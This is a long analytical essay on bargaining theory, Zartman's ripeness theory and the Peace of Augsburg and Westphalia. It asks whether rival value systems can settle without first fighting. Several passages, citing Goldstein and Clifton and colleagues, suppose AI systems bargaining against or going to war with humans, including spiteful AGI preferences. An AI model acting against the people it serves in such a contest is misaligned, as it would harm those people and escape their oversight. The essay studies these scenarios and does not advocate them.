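# Ripeness, exhaustion and whether rival value systems can settle without fighting first

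## What it would mean for agreement to require earlier conflict

Disputes between religions, and between political ideologies, often end without either side changing its mind. The Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in central Europe in 1648. Catholics and Protestants remained as far apart on doctrine as before, but they now had terms on which they could live next to one another. Many of the best-known agreements of this kind came after long wars. In *Ripeness*, the political scientist William Zartman (2000) argues that parties negotiate seriously only once they see themselves in a painful deadlock and sense a way out. The question here is whether groups with opposed values can come to terms without fighting first.

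A value system is a set of aims or moral convictions, held by a community, a state or an AI system, about how to use the world and its resources. A settlement is an agreement on coexistence or division that the parties accept while their values still differ. If one side converts the other, the dispute ends without a settlement.

Some writers on the long-run effects of AI ask whether agreement must follow conflict in a dispute that has not yet begun. Once AI can do nearly all the work humans do, some mix of people, institutions and AI systems (the "post-AI parties") may bargain over the long-term future, including resources far beyond the Earth. If rival value systems can settle only after a war, their prospects are poor, because a war fought with such technology might leave little to divide.

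### The inefficiency puzzle

War destroys part of what the parties are fighting over, so Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes the prize as a pie that shrinks once fighting starts. Some division of the original pie would usually have given both sides more than they hold after the war. Why, then, do they not agree on that division before fighting?

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the modern form of the puzzle. A government may reasonably expect to gain more from a war than the war will cost. In hindsight, though, both sides would have been better off reaching the same result without fighting, even if the costs were small and the winner is pleased with its gains. The only exception Fearon allows is a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake.

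*Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) traces how this changed the study of war. Older accounts explained wars by their motives, such as territory, status or a ruler's ego. Since the mid-1990s, many scholars have treated a conflict of interest as only the start of an explanation, and have looked for what kept the parties from bargaining their way out of it. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* compares the puzzle to Hicks's paradox in labour economics. A strike costs both the firm and the workers money, so both would do better to sign the eventual contract at the outset.

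### The settlement range

Suppose A and B must divide 100 units of something both want. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A would win with probability 0.6, and war costs each side the equivalent of 10 units. On average, fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A therefore accepts any share of at least 50, and B accepts any share of at least 30, which leaves A with at most 70. The settlement range is the set of divisions that give both sides at least as much as they would expect from fighting, which here means A gets between 50 and 70. In Fearon's notation the prize is 1, A's chance of winning is *p*, the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, and the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

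The width of the range is the sum of the two sides' costs, here 20 units, regardless of A's strength. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves up to 70–90 but is still 20 units wide. This is why Lake and Wan hold that power affects who gets more from a settlement but not how likely war is.

Fearon notes, however, that his cost terms also reflect how much each side cares about winning, so the same physical damage counts for less when the stakes are higher. If the prize were worth a thousand times as much to both sides and the damage stayed the same, each side's cost would fall from 10 units to 0.01, and the range would shrink to between 59.99 and 60.01. That is worrying for disputes between faiths and for claims on whole galaxies. Risk aversion can widen the range again. Fearon points out that two risk-averse sides would find agreements they both prefer to war even if war cost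 them nothing. Damage to the prize itself can also widen the range. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers war between humans and AI systems and assumes that it destroys a fixed fraction of the resources at stake. If a fifth of the 100 units is lost, A expects 0.6 × 80 = 48 from war and B expects 32. A's share can then lie between 48 and 68, and the width of the range stays at a fifth of the prize however valuable the prize is.

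The usual benchmark for where in the range the parties will settle is the mathematician John Nash's solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get with no agreement. For A and B this means maximising (*x* − 50)(70 − *x*), where *x* is A's share, which gives *x* = 60. Each side gains the 10 units it would have lost by fighting. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies this kind of bargaining theory to humans and AI. In its model, humans influence AI through the resources they provide, such as labour and chips, and the losses they can impose. Once AI can do nearly all human work, their labour gives humans much less leverage, and their share would fall without any fighting.

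Fearon's result rests on three assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently; neither side prefers a gamble on everything to a sure share of equal average value; and the prize is divisible. Fearon argues that parties can in principle make a prize divisible by paying each other or linking issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. He concedes that states often seem to find such arrangements difficult or impossible, and suspects that the obstacle is more often domestic politics than the nature of the prize. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) apply the puzzle to artificial general intelligences, AI systems with broadly human-level abilities or better, and look at preferences that would weaken it. A spiteful agent values harm to its opponent, which offsets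 part of its own losses from war. If spite cut B's net cost from 10 units to 4, B would hold out for 36 and the range would end at 64. Clifton and colleagues consider it unlikely that conflict would be literally costless to such an agent, but any reduction in its net cost leaves less room for a deal.

Two sides may fail to settle even when there is a wide range of agreements both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that wars happen because parties hide their strength and resolve from each other and cannot always commit to keeping a bargain.

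### Why rival values might gain from compromise

Unlike A and B, rival value systems often want different things, which can make compromise worth more. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, with the winner free to impose its values on everything within reach. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if it means losing most wild habitat. Each movement has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

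Now the welfarists offer to eliminate only 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals. They will start with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on, and keep some of every kind. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 per cent as good as total victory. Each side then gets 60 per cent of the value of total victory for certain, instead of an expected 50 per cent. This gain comes from each side giving up what it values least, since the example leaves out any savings from avoiding the race.

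The terms of a settlement still depend on power. Tomasik ties each side's share to its chance of winning and accepts that this amounts to "might makes right". In one example, he gives the ecologists an 80 per cent chance of winning and assumes a particular trade-off between the two sets of values. The Nash bargaining solution is then worth about 88 to the ecologists and 34 to the welfarists, compared with the 80 and 20 they could expect from racing.

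The argument fails for some value systems. Tomasik describes an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. For that agent, an even chance of getting all the matter in reach is worth twice as much as getting half of it for certain, so it would rather gamble. He also considers two risk-neutral agents, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. A sure two-thirds to one-third split is worth no more to them than a race with the same odds. Whether they gain by settling therefore depends only on the resources a contest would use up or destroy, as it does for A and B.

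Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reaches a similar mixed verdict about the period after advanced AI. If one group wants a conventionally good society and another wants to maximise total wellbeing across the universe, the first could take the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly all they wanted. The gains from trade shrink when both sides always want more resources and each wants them for its own particular purpose. They can also shrink when two views are alike. In one of the essay's examples, people who worship different gods probably have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no single act of worship serves both gods. A party could also extract concessions by threatening to create whatever its rival most hates, and even a few threats carried out could cancel much of the benefit of trade.

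Tomasik thinks it would be easiest to divide up space before anyone sends out the first self-replicating probes, because checking compliance across galaxies would be extremely hard. But he does not want his own side, the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering, to settle early for too little, because he expects it to grow. A party that expects to be stronger later has a reason to wait even if it does not want a fight.

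### Three claims about fighting and agreement

People who say that peace comes after war may mean any of three things.

The frequency claim is that settlements between rival value systems have usually followed fighting. Testing it requires counting the settlements that no war preceded, which are easy to miss. Lake and Wan report that most earlier studies looked only at wars that had happened. When researchers counted every pair of states that could have fought, they found that war was rare, even between some states with real conflicts of interest. A list of famous peace treaties is therefore poor evidence for the frequency claim. The claim could still be true, because two states may avoid war by leaving a quarrel unresolved or because one gives way. Zartman himself writes that few, if any, studies of early settlements exist. Tomasik wonders whether something similar is true of animals, which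 often size each other up and back off; the fights people notice may be the cases in which this failed.

The causal claim is that fighting helps bring about settlements. It could be false even if the frequency claim were true. The hardest disputes are the most likely to lead to war, and when they are settled, the treaty comes after the war whether or not the war helped produce it. The causal claim could also be true of some disputes and false of others, since some enemies may learn their limits from a war while others come out of it with more to avenge.

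The necessity claim is that no settlement is possible without earlier fighting. One clear counterexample would refute it. The inefficiency puzzle can't refute it by itself, because it shows only that a better deal usually exists, and the parties may be unable to reach that deal until they have fought. The strategist Edward Luttwak (1999), in *Give War a Chance*, comes close to the necessity claim when he writes that war "brings peace only after passing a culminating phase of violence". But he is writing about wars already under way, and he could be right about all of them even if most disputes never became wars.

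### Four kinds of prior conflict

The strength of the claim that agreement requires earlier conflict depends on what counts as earlier conflict. The clearest case is a war between the parties themselves, in which they suffer the losses themselves and see firsthand what the other side can do.

Rivals may also have learned from watching someone else's war. Goldstein observes that human adversaries usually know a good deal about each other's chances from earlier wars and familiar weapons, whereas there has not yet been a war between humans and AI systems to learn from. But if other people's wars count as earlier conflict, history can hardly test the claim that agreement requires it, because every settlement has come after a war somewhere.

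The earlier conflict may be only a threatened war. Zartman cites the South African negotiations of 1990–94, which the parties opened and pursued because both saw a catastrophe coming, not because of the casualties at the time. The example is imperfect because armed struggle and deadly political violence had gone on for years, but the full civil war that many feared never came. In the example of A and B, A's minimum of 50 and B's minimum of 30 both come from a war that neither has fought, so every settlement in the model depends on the threat of war. If a threat counts as prior conflict, the necessity claim is true of all such bargains almost by definition.

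Finally, the conflict may be non-violent, as in strikes, boycotts and sit-ins. Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963) presents negotiation as the purpose of direct action, which creates a crisis so that a community that has refused to negotiate must face the issue. Such action hurts the other side's interests without killing anyone, and the same arithmetic applies. If A and B each lost only 2 units by fighting, whoever won, and A's chance of winning were still 0.6, the settlement range would run from 58 to 62. The parties would suffer less harm from the contest, but would also have less reason to avoid it.

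The claim that agreement requires earlier conflict would matter most for post-AI parties in its strongest form, which says that the parties must first have fought each other. If that is false, and fighting helps only by supplying something else, such as knowledge of who is stronger, the parties might be able to get that thing without fighting. They could agree on a forecast of who would win a war and divide the prize accordingly. They could commit in advance to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Or they could bargain before anyone knows who will be strong, while each still has reason to fear ending up as the weaker side.

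## Ripeness: Zartman's theory of when parties negotiate

A deal that both sides would prefer to fighting usually exists before a war begins. Ripeness theory is about when they start to look for it. Zartman contrasts two schools of thought on negotiation. According to the older school, parties settle when someone finds the right terms, such as a midpoint between their demands. According to the other, to which Zartman belongs, parties settle when their other ways of getting what they want have failed, and they then take up proposals that have often been around for years. He accepts that the terms matter, but thinks that good terms achieve nothing if they come at the wrong time.

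### A painful deadlock and a way out

Ripeness has two parts, and both are perceptions. The first is a mutually hurting stalemate, in which each side believes it cannot win by escalating and finds the deadlock painful. The sides need not suffer equally or for the same reasons, and neither has to be exhausted, since an army with plenty of men and shells left may still see no way to win. The second part is the sense of a way out. Each side must think that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one, though neither needs a particular solution in mind. Zartman calls the belief that the other side will answer concessions with concessions "requitement".

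Zartman describes the hurting stalemate in game theory terms as a change from a prisoner's dilemma to a game of chicken. As an invented example, suppose each side can hold out or concede. If both concede, each gets 3. If only one concedes, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both hold out, each gets 2. Each side then does better by holding out, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1), so the fighting goes on. If the deadlock becomes so painful that each side gets 0 when both hold out, a side facing a stubborn enemy does better by conceding, because it gets 1 rather than 0. But each side would still rather the other gave way first, so pain alone may not get them talking. They also need some reason to expect that a concession will bring one in return.

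A catastrophe can help bring parties to negotiate by giving them a deadline or a warning, whether it is approaching, has just happened or has narrowly missed them. Zartman compares the stalemate to a plateau and the catastrophe to a precipice, where things suddenly get much worse. The definition doesn't require a catastrophe, because a stalemate can hurt without one.

Since both conditions are perceptions, the facts matter only if the parties notice them. An impasse that is obvious to outsiders doesn't make a conflict ripe if the generals on either side still expect to win. If both sides believe they are in a hurting stalemate, they are in one, even if their evidence is weak. Zartman still expects heavy losses to make the perception more likely. To find out whether a conflict is ripe, he would look at what leaders say about their pain and their prospects, compare this with casualties and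 costs, and check whether they think they could reach a deal with the other side.

Zartman claims that ripeness is necessary for negotiations to begin, but not sufficient. The parties or a mediator must also act on it. If nobody does, the parties may lose faith in a negotiated solution or start hoping for victory again. He excludes talks that a party enters only to rest its troops, rearm or satisfy a foreign patron. He also explains only why serious talks begin, not why they succeed. Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, reports that between 1940 and 1990 states resolved 55 per cent of their wars with each other through negotiation, compared with 20 per cent of civil wars. Talks in civil wars usually failed unless an outside power agreed to enforce the terms.

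A "side" in a war is seldom a single decision-maker. Zartman draws here on Stephen Stedman's study of the negotiations that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe. Stedman found that some but not all of the parties had to see a hurting stalemate, that the soldiers' view mattered most in each camp, and that foreign patrons could see the deadlock before the parties they supported did. He also found that the way out could appeal to several parties because each expected to win under the new arrangements, though not all of them could.

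### El Salvador in November 1989

El Salvador's government had been fighting the rebels of the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN) for about a decade, and several peace initiatives had failed. In November 1989 the rebels launched the largest offensive of the war. They fought their way into the main cities, including the capital, but could not overthrow the government.

Álvaro de Soto, the United Nations diplomat who mediated the peace, later described what each side concluded from this, in an account Zartman quotes at length. The rebels had hoped to set off a popular uprising, but none came. The political right and the country's elites found that the army could not protect them, let alone crush the insurgents. De Soto writes that the idea then took hold that neither side could win or bear the pain of continuing. In his view, the conflict was now ripe. The final peace agreement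 followed in January 1992, more than two years later.

The case fits the theory well, because one event changed the expectations of both sides. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the battle. By de Soto's account, the rebels had been reviewing their strategy since 1988 and had begun to doubt that time was on their side. The Cold War was also ending, which changed what each side could expect from its foreign backers. And de Soto was looking back on a success; nobody would cite the offensive as a ripe moment if it had led to five more years of war.

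### The charge of tautology

If people can recognise a ripe moment only because successful talks followed it, the theory can never be wrong, since any failure can be explained by saying the mediator came too early. Zartman lists Marieke Kleiboer, Roy Licklider and Barbara Walter among the scholars who have called the concept tautological. *Evaluating “Ripeness” and “Hurting Stalemate” in Mediated International Conflicts* (Schrodt, Yilmaz and Gerner, 2003) collects further examples. The psychologist Jeffrey Rubin wrote that a ripe moment exists "by definition" when efforts at de-escalation succeed. Stedman, though he uses the concept, compared it to an American judge's remark about pornography: "I know it when I see it."

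Zartman replies that a researcher can identify ripeness without knowing what happened next. In Burundi's civil war, for example, the military balance was shifting rapidly. A researcher could ask whether this had convinced the parties that they were deadlocked, and whether their spokesmen thought the other side was ready to look for a solution. This answers the logical objection, because the theory would be false if serious talks opened while one side still expected to win by fighting. A case in which both leaderships said they could not win and wanted a way out, but never talked, would only confirm that ripeness is not sufficient.

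In practice the theory is hard to disprove. A defender can always say that talks which seem to contradict it were not serious, and someone who knows that talks took place can usually find earlier evidence of weariness, such as a general's remark from the month before. Zartman concedes that his theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will come. Chester Crocker, the American diplomat who mediated between Angola, Cuba and South Africa in the 1980s, listed several signs of ripeness but added that timing was "a matter of feel and instinct".

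Negotiated surrender is a more direct problem for the theory. A side that is losing badly may offer terms to stop its losses, and the winner may accept them to avoid having to finish the war. The two sides then reach an agreement without a mutual stalemate, since only one of them is desperate. Zartman could reply that his theory is about the search for a joint solution, which surrender is not, but this would answer the objection only by narrowing the theory.

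Northern Ireland shows how hard it can be to learn what the parties perceive. British intelligence and the deputy leader of Sinn Féin, the political arm of the Irish Republican Army, exchanged messages through an intermediary for years. When a reporter exposed the channel, leaders on both sides hurried to excuse themselves to followers who thought such contact improper. An observer who relied on public statements, as Zartman's method partly requires, would have missed much of what the leaders were prepared to consider. Connolly and Doyle still find ripeness a useful concept there, and in *Ripe moments for Exiting Political Violence* they apply a refined version of it to the Sunningdale Agreement of 1973, the Anglo-Irish Agreement of 1985 and the Belfast Agreement of 1998. Sunningdale collapsed within months, so they can compare a failure with a success, although they too work with hindsight.

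### Readiness as a matter of degree

The psychologist Dean Pruitt kept most of Zartman's ideas but replaced ripeness, a single condition that a pair of enemies either meets or does not, with "readiness", which each side has to a greater or lesser degree (*Whither Ripeness Theory?*, 2005). A party's readiness depends on its motivation to end the conflict and its optimism that negotiation will work.

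Pruitt (2015), in *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict*, explains where motivation and optimism come from. A party's motivation grows when it sees that it is not winning, and grows more when it sees that it is losing or when the costs or risks become intolerable. Pressure from powerful outsiders can also raise readiness, and if strong enough can push a party into talks that it expects to fail. A readier party is more likely to propose or accept negotiation, and secret, exploratory contacts require less readiness than formal talks. This version of the theory accounts for surrender better, since a losing side can be very ready while the winner is only moderately so.

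Optimism is harder to explain, because enemies in a long conflict tend to assume that no middle ground exists. Pruitt studied three conflicts in which optimism grew, and in each it came mainly from secret communication before formal talks. In 1993 Norwegian hosts brought together Israeli academics with links to their government and officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). After five meetings in about four months, Israel was hopeful enough to send diplomats. South Africa's government and its opponents followed a similar path. In Northern Ireland, messages passed for about nine years from Sinn Féin to a moderate nationalist party, then to the Irish government, then to the British, and back again, without Sinn Féin and the British meeting. Each of the three conflicts also had at least one other secret channel, which let leaders check what they were hearing.

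Pruitt attributes the difference in warmth and speed to what the parties could do for each other. Israel's government wanted the PLO's help in preventing another Palestinian uprising and containing the Islamist movement Hamas. The PLO had lost most of its funding, feared that Hamas would displace it, and needed Israel's cooperation to gain control of territory. In Northern Ireland, the republicans could offer Britain only an end to their attacks. Enemies who need each other's help have a reason to talk beyond the wish to stop suffering, but that reason can be mistaken or temporary. Pruitt notes that the PLO proved unwilling or unable to do what Israel had hoped, and he counts the settlement as lasting only seven years. All three of his conflicts reached formal negotiation, so they show how optimism can develop but not whether its absence explains why other enemies never talk.

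Readiness theory also accounts for politics within each side. Pruitt treats a conflict as ripe to the extent that a broad coalition of people across both sides is ready to negotiate. The better armed or organised the extremists are, the broader that coalition has to be to absorb them or stop them from wrecking an agreement. This makes the theory more complicated, and it is still better at explaining past peace processes than at predicting new ones.

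### Tests of the theory

One way to test ripeness is to compare the effects of mediation with those of fighting. Mooradian and Druckman (1999), in *Hurting Stalemate or Mediation?*, did this for the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region of Azerbaijan. They recorded nearly 4,000 events from 1990 through 1995 and scored each from +3 (a significant step towards peace) to −3 (substantial violence against an opponent). The level of violence did not change after any of the mediators' six attempts to get the parties to negotiate, but it did change significantly between the months before and the months after a period of intense combat from April 1993 to February 1994.

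Mooradian and Druckman take this as support for the view that a hurting stalemate is a condition for negotiating a ceasefire. Their result is good evidence that mediation alone was not enough, but weaker evidence for a stalemate. Azerbaijan may have stopped because it was beaten, since the Armenian forces ended the fighting in control of the region and much Azerbaijani land around it. *The Failure of The Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict Resolution*, by Boban and Blažević, describes a quarter of a century of international mediation after the armistice of May 1994 in which the parties never reached a final settlement. Azerbaijan retook the territory by force in 2020 and 2023.

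Schrodt and colleagues looked for ripeness in news agency reports. They used software to code stories about conflicts in the Balkans and West Africa, between Israel and the Palestinians, and between Israel and Lebanon, and counted acts of conflict, cooperation and negotiation each month. The series covered 154 to 284 months. They then correlated each month's negotiation with conflict up to 20 months earlier and later. If a painful stalemate leads to talks and the talks relieve it, negotiation should correlate positively with earlier conflict and negatively with conflict some time later.

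The sheer amount of conflict did not follow this pattern. It was high before negotiation and stayed high afterwards. A measure of change did better. If *X*<sub>t</sub> is the number of acts of conflict in month *t*, the measure is

(*X*<sub>t</sub> + … + *X*<sub>t−5</sub>) − (*X*<sub>t−k</sub> + … + *X*<sub>t−k−5</sub>),

which is the total for the latest six months minus the total for the six months ending *k* months earlier. With *k* = 8, the figure for December is the total for July to December minus the total for the previous November to April. In the Balkans and in the conflict between Israel and Lebanon, negotiation tended to come at about the time conflict had risen, and conflict fell relative to its earlier level some 8 to 12 months later. Between Israel and the Palestinians the rise came a year or more before the talks. In West Africa it peaked after them.

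Schrodt and colleagues call their effort a "mixed success". The same measure, applied to acts of cooperation, also fell after negotiation, and it moved much as the conflict measure did in every conflict except the Israeli-Palestinian one. The researchers suspect that news agencies lose interest once the killing slows and report fewer acts of both kinds. If so, some of the apparent decline in conflict is a decline in reporting. A spike in violence also tends to subside whether or not anyone negotiates. In a stalemate, Zartman's plateau, the level of fighting would stay roughly constant, so a measure that responds to sudden increases seems closer to his precipice. The results fit better with the idea that parties talk when conditions are getting worse than with the idea that they talk after a long deadlock.

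Anna Pechenkina and Jakana Thomas come closer to measuring deadlock itself. In *Battle Stalemates and Rebel Negotiation Attempts in Civil Wars*, they use monthly data on 63 pairings of an African government with a rebel group between 1997 and 2010. The more drawn battles there were, the sooner the rebels demanded negotiations. They argue that a draw proves the rebels can resist the army, which a defeat does not, without raising hopes of winning the war, as a victory would. Because they identify stalemates from the battles rather than from the talks, the charge of circularity does not apply. But they observe only the rebels' demands, while Zartman's condition concerns both sides.

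Battlefield conditions other than stalemate also affect diplomacy. *Rebels at the Gates*, an analysis of 46 African civil conflicts, finds that where battles are fought, how fast they move and how widely they are scattered all matter. A government might start to take talks seriously as the fighting nears its capital, even without a deadlock.

This evidence suggests that a stalemate or a sharp deterioration makes negotiation more likely among parties already at war. It does not show that parties negotiate only under those conditions, and these researchers studied only disputes that had already turned violent.

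### Ripening a conflict on purpose

If parties negotiate only when they are in a painful deadlock, efforts to settle a dispute before it turns violent are unpromising, because ripeness is hard to achieve so early. Zartman himself finds this implication of his theory sobering. He writes that the ripe moment "becomes the godchild of brinkmanship", because anyone who wants to ripen a conflict must escalate it to a stalemate and then escalate it further until the stalemate hurts.

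Mediators can sometimes avoid this. If the parties are deadlocked but have not recognised it, persuasion may be enough. Crocker in southern Africa and Henry Kissinger in the talks on Israel's withdrawal from the Sinai both stressed how much the conflict was hurting the parties and how few alternatives they had. If there is no deadlock, an outside power may try to create one. Zartman mentions American arms, which kept Israel in the fight in October 1973 and Morocco in 1981, and NATO's bombing of Bosnian Serb positions in 1995. The American envoy Richard Holbrooke also had to persuade Bosnia's president, Alija Izetbegović, that his advancing forces had probably gone as far as they could. The parties reached a peace agreement at Dayton that November.

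Such pressure can backfire badly. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999 to force it to accept terms on Kosovo. Yugoslav forces responded by killing thousands of Albanian civilians and driving some 850,000 out of the province before the Yugoslav government gave in that June. Some committed believers treat added pain as a reason to fight on. Zartman warns that mediators who manipulate the conflict risk losing the neutrality that made them useful.

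Waiting for a conflict to ripen can be dangerous. In June 1991 the American secretary of state James Baker visited Belgrade and reported that the parties would not begin a serious dialogue about Yugoslavia's future until they felt "a greater sense of urgency and danger". The wars that broke up the country started within days. Holbrooke later called Baker's judgement a crucial misreading. Crocker thought a mediator who finds a conflict unripe should stay close to the parties, offer them fresh ideas and become the channel they will use when they are ready.

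### Recognising a stalemate early

The definition of ripeness doesn't require a war. A hurting stalemate is partly a belief about the future, and two sides could come to that belief before many people have died. Zartman makes this point using South Africa as an example. He also suggests that some parties recognise a stalemate at a low level of conflict, when they can usually start solving the problem fairly easily, while others recognise it at a high level, as in the conflicts that become well known. As evidence for early recognition, he cites the huge number of potential conflicts that never escalated.

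That evidence is thin, since few studies of early settlements exist, and the parties to some of those conflicts may have lost interest without ever foreseeing a deadlock. Zartman also questions how parties that settle before they have suffered for their cause would establish how much the issue matters to each of them.

His pessimism about prevention therefore depends on a further generalisation as well as the two conditions: that people seldom accept that they are deadlocked until they have tried hard to break out. This may well be true of the wars in his examples, but it need not be true of disputes in general.

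### Attraction in place of pain

Parties might also settle because an agreement offers them something good, which Zartman calls a mutually enticing opportunity. In his later essay *Ripeness revisited*, he defines this as terms that resolve the dispute and that both sides think would serve their needs and interests better than the status quo.

He uses the idea mainly to explain what happens once talks have begun. Pain brings the parties into talks, but if it is their only motive, they will stop at a ceasefire, which may collapse as soon as one of them thinks it can win again. His examples include Vietnam between 1973 and 1975. To reach a lasting settlement, the negotiators have to design a future that both sides want. Sticher, in *Healing Stalemates*, similarly distinguishes ripeness for opening negotiations, for making concessions and for settling. Sticher argues that ceasefires can help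 at all three stages, even though one might expect them to delay agreement by easing the pain.

If an attractive opportunity could also bring parties to talks, rival value systems could settle without first reaching a painful deadlock. Tomasik's bargain between ecologists and animal welfarists, in which each side gives up what it values least, is the kind of offer that might open talks. Zartman would welcome such opportunities but has found few examples. He names the opening of the Madrid peace process on the Middle East and, more tentatively, border disputes that two states set aside to develop the area together. Madrid is a doubtful example of talks without prior fighting, since Israel and its neighbours had already fought several wars.

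Zartman explains the shortage with prospect theory, an account of how people make choices under risk. People tend to be cautious when they stand to gain and willing to gamble when they are trying to avoid a loss. A promising deal therefore attracts them less than one might expect, and after heavy losses they are tempted to escalate in the hope of recovering what they have lost. *Ripeness revisited* adds that a painless stalemate may be quite comfortable, because it leaves options open and spares leaders a risky decision.

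Suppose, as an invented example, that the status quo is worth 50 to a leader, and that a deal would be worth 70 if the other side kept it and 20 if the other side cheated. The leader should sign only if the chance that the other side will comply is above 60 per cent. If a hurting stalemate cuts the value of the status quo to 30, the chance only has to be above 20 per cent. Without the stalemate, the value of a successful deal would have to rise from 70 to 170 to lower the threshold that far. In this example, a 20-point fall in the value of the status quo makes up for as much distrust as a 100-point rise in the value of a successful deal.

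The shortage may also reflect where scholars have looked, since two states that settle a border dispute to build a dam together do not appear in a data set of wars.

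## Exhaustion and the Peace of Westphalia

Exhaustion is the loss of the means or the will to go on fighting, whatever a side thinks of its chances. Zartman's theory doesn't require it, but people often explain the end of a long war by saying that both sides were exhausted. The usual example is the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, which killed at least five million people in the Holy Roman Empire, about a fifth of its population.

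### What would count as exhaustion

If an outsider offered to pay both armies for another year, a government that had only run out of money would accept and go on fighting. A government that saw itself in a stalemate would still want terms, because it would expect to gain nothing from another year of the same fighting. Historians can look for signs of each condition. Unpaid troops, empty treasuries and campaigns that shrink for lack of recruits suggest that the means to fight have run out. Mutinies and mass desertion suggest a loss of will. The best evidence of a stalemate is a private letter or minute in which leaders who could still mount a campaign doubt that it would achieve anything.

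In a defeat, only the loser's bargaining position collapses, so the winner can raise its demands and get most of them. People who have changed their minds no longer want what they fought for. Evidence of such a change comes mostly after the war, if they recover their strength and still don't revive their old claims.

Exhaustion wears off, so a treaty that rests on it alone is in danger once governments have refilled their treasuries and a new generation has reached fighting age.

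### The Peace of Augsburg

Catholics and Protestants in the Empire already had a settlement when the war began. The Empire was a loose union of principalities, bishoprics and self-governing cities, mostly in what is now Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic. Its senior princes elected the emperor, and had chosen only Habsburgs since 1438. The rulers and cities with seats in its assembly, the imperial diet, were called its "estates". After two short wars, in 1546–47 and 1552, the estates met at Augsburg and agreed the settlement in 1555 with King Ferdinand, who was acting for his brother, Emperor Charles V.

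In *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, from the collection German History in Documents and Images, Catholic and Lutheran estates promised not to make war on each other over religion. With some exceptions, each ruler could choose between the two faiths for his territory. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property, pay their dues and leave. Serfs still needed their lord's permission, as German History Intersections' *Ius emigrandi of the Religious Peace of Augsburg (1555)* explains. In cities where people already practised both faiths, both would continue.

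The historian Peter Wilson (2018), in *The 30 Years’ War (1618-48) and the Second Defenestration of Prague*, points out that 63 years of relative peace followed the Peace of Augsburg in 1555. Germany did not have a longer peace until 2008, when the one that began in 1945 passed 63 years. In France, by contrast, Catholics murdered at least 10,000 Protestants in the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572. Augsburg came after fighting, so it is not an example of agreement without war, but that fighting was far shorter than the Thirty Years' War.

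The negotiators left several disputes open. The one with the most at stake concerned the lands that bishops and abbots governed as princes, about a seventh of the Empire. The two sides could not agree whether a Catholic bishop who became a Lutheran could keep his principality, and they recorded the disagreement in the text. Ferdinand then decreed, on the emperor's authority, that the bishop must resign and a Catholic must succeed him. Protestant princes had two reasons to resist. Noble families relied on church posts to provide for younger sons and unmarried daughters, and if these lands stayed Catholic, Catholics would always be able to outvote Protestants in the Empire's institutions.

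The peace also protected only the Church property that Protestant rulers had held since before 1552, which left later seizures open to challenge. It excluded every faith except Catholicism and Lutheranism. Calvinism, or the Reformed faith, a stricter branch of Protestantism, therefore had no clear legal standing when it spread among German rulers from the 1560s.

Some of this vagueness was deliberate. In *War and Peace at the Emergence of Modernity*, Schilling describes a legal technique called dissimulation, in which negotiators set insoluble questions aside and used ambiguous wording to hide their remaining differences. He credits Augsburg with two or three generations of calm, but thinks its legal barriers gave way once a later generation was more willing to risk war. Historians disagree about whether the vagueness made war inevitable. *The Thirty Years War 1618-48*, Wilson's review of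 recent books on the war, contrasts Axel Gotthard, who thinks the two camps could no longer communicate by 1608, with Johannes Burkhardt, who points to continued talks between them. The leading Catholic and Calvinist princes met to reduce tension as late as February 1618.

### How the war spread

The crisis began in Bohemia, where the future Emperor Ferdinand II was reserving new court and military posts for Catholics. In May 1618 Protestant nobles threw two Habsburg councillors and a secretary out of a window in Prague Castle. They then offered the Bohemian crown to Frederick V, the Calvinist ruler of the Palatinate on the Rhine. Wilson notes that neither the rebels nor the Habsburgs wanted a long war and both thought a show of strength would be enough.

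The Habsburgs won decisively at White Mountain, near Prague, in 1620. They confiscated the rebels' estates and gave Frederick's lands and titles to his Catholic relative, Maximilian of Bavaria. These seizures created many exiles with little left to lose, who helped foreign rulers raise armies and gave them a respectable reason to intervene. The Dutch, who were fighting Spain, paid anyone who would keep the Austrian Habsburgs busy. Denmark intervened in 1625 and had lost by 1629.

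That year Ferdinand II issued the Edict of Restitution, which ordered Protestants to return all the church property they had taken since 1552. Sweden invaded in 1630. The Habsburgs won a major victory at Nördlingen in 1634, and the emperor made peace with most of the Protestant princes at Prague in 1635. But France openly entered the war the same year to stop him from winning.

Catholic France fought alongside Protestant Sweden, and most of the Lutheran princes in Germany tried to stay neutral or backed the Catholic emperor. Wilson therefore rejects the view that the war was primarily religious, and puts more weight on princes who wanted a better position within the Empire. The treaty's drafters, however, named the grievances between the confessions as the main cause. The war is still a fair test of whether rival faiths need to fight before they settle, since they did have to settle, but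 religious hostility can't explain all thirty years of fighting.

### The religious terms of 1648

The Peace of Westphalia consisted of two treaties signed on 24 October 1648 in Osnabrück and Münster. The translation in German History in Documents and Images shows that the negotiators kept the Peace of Augsburg in force and added rules for the points it had left open.

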